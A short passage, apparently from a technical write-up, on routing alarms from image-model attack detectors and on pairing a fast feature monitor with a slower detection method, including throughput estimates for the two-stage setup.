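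An operator could also keep the two scores separate. A large residual with ordinary features suggests a faulty camera, which a technician can check. A small residual with unusual features could come from an attack or from compression, so the next step is to look at the file format and the sender's other queries. Keeping the scores separate adds no information, but it lets the operator send different alarms to different people.

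Speed can matter as much as accuracy when the scores run in sequence. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast monitor of the model's features, with a low threshold, and passing the inputs it flags to their slower method. The slower method takes 120 milliseconds per image, so a million images would take about 33 hours on one graphics card. If the first stage flagged 5% of them, the second would take less than two hours. The second stage cannot catch attacks that the first one misses, so a residual norm would be a poor first stage where small perturbations are the main concern.
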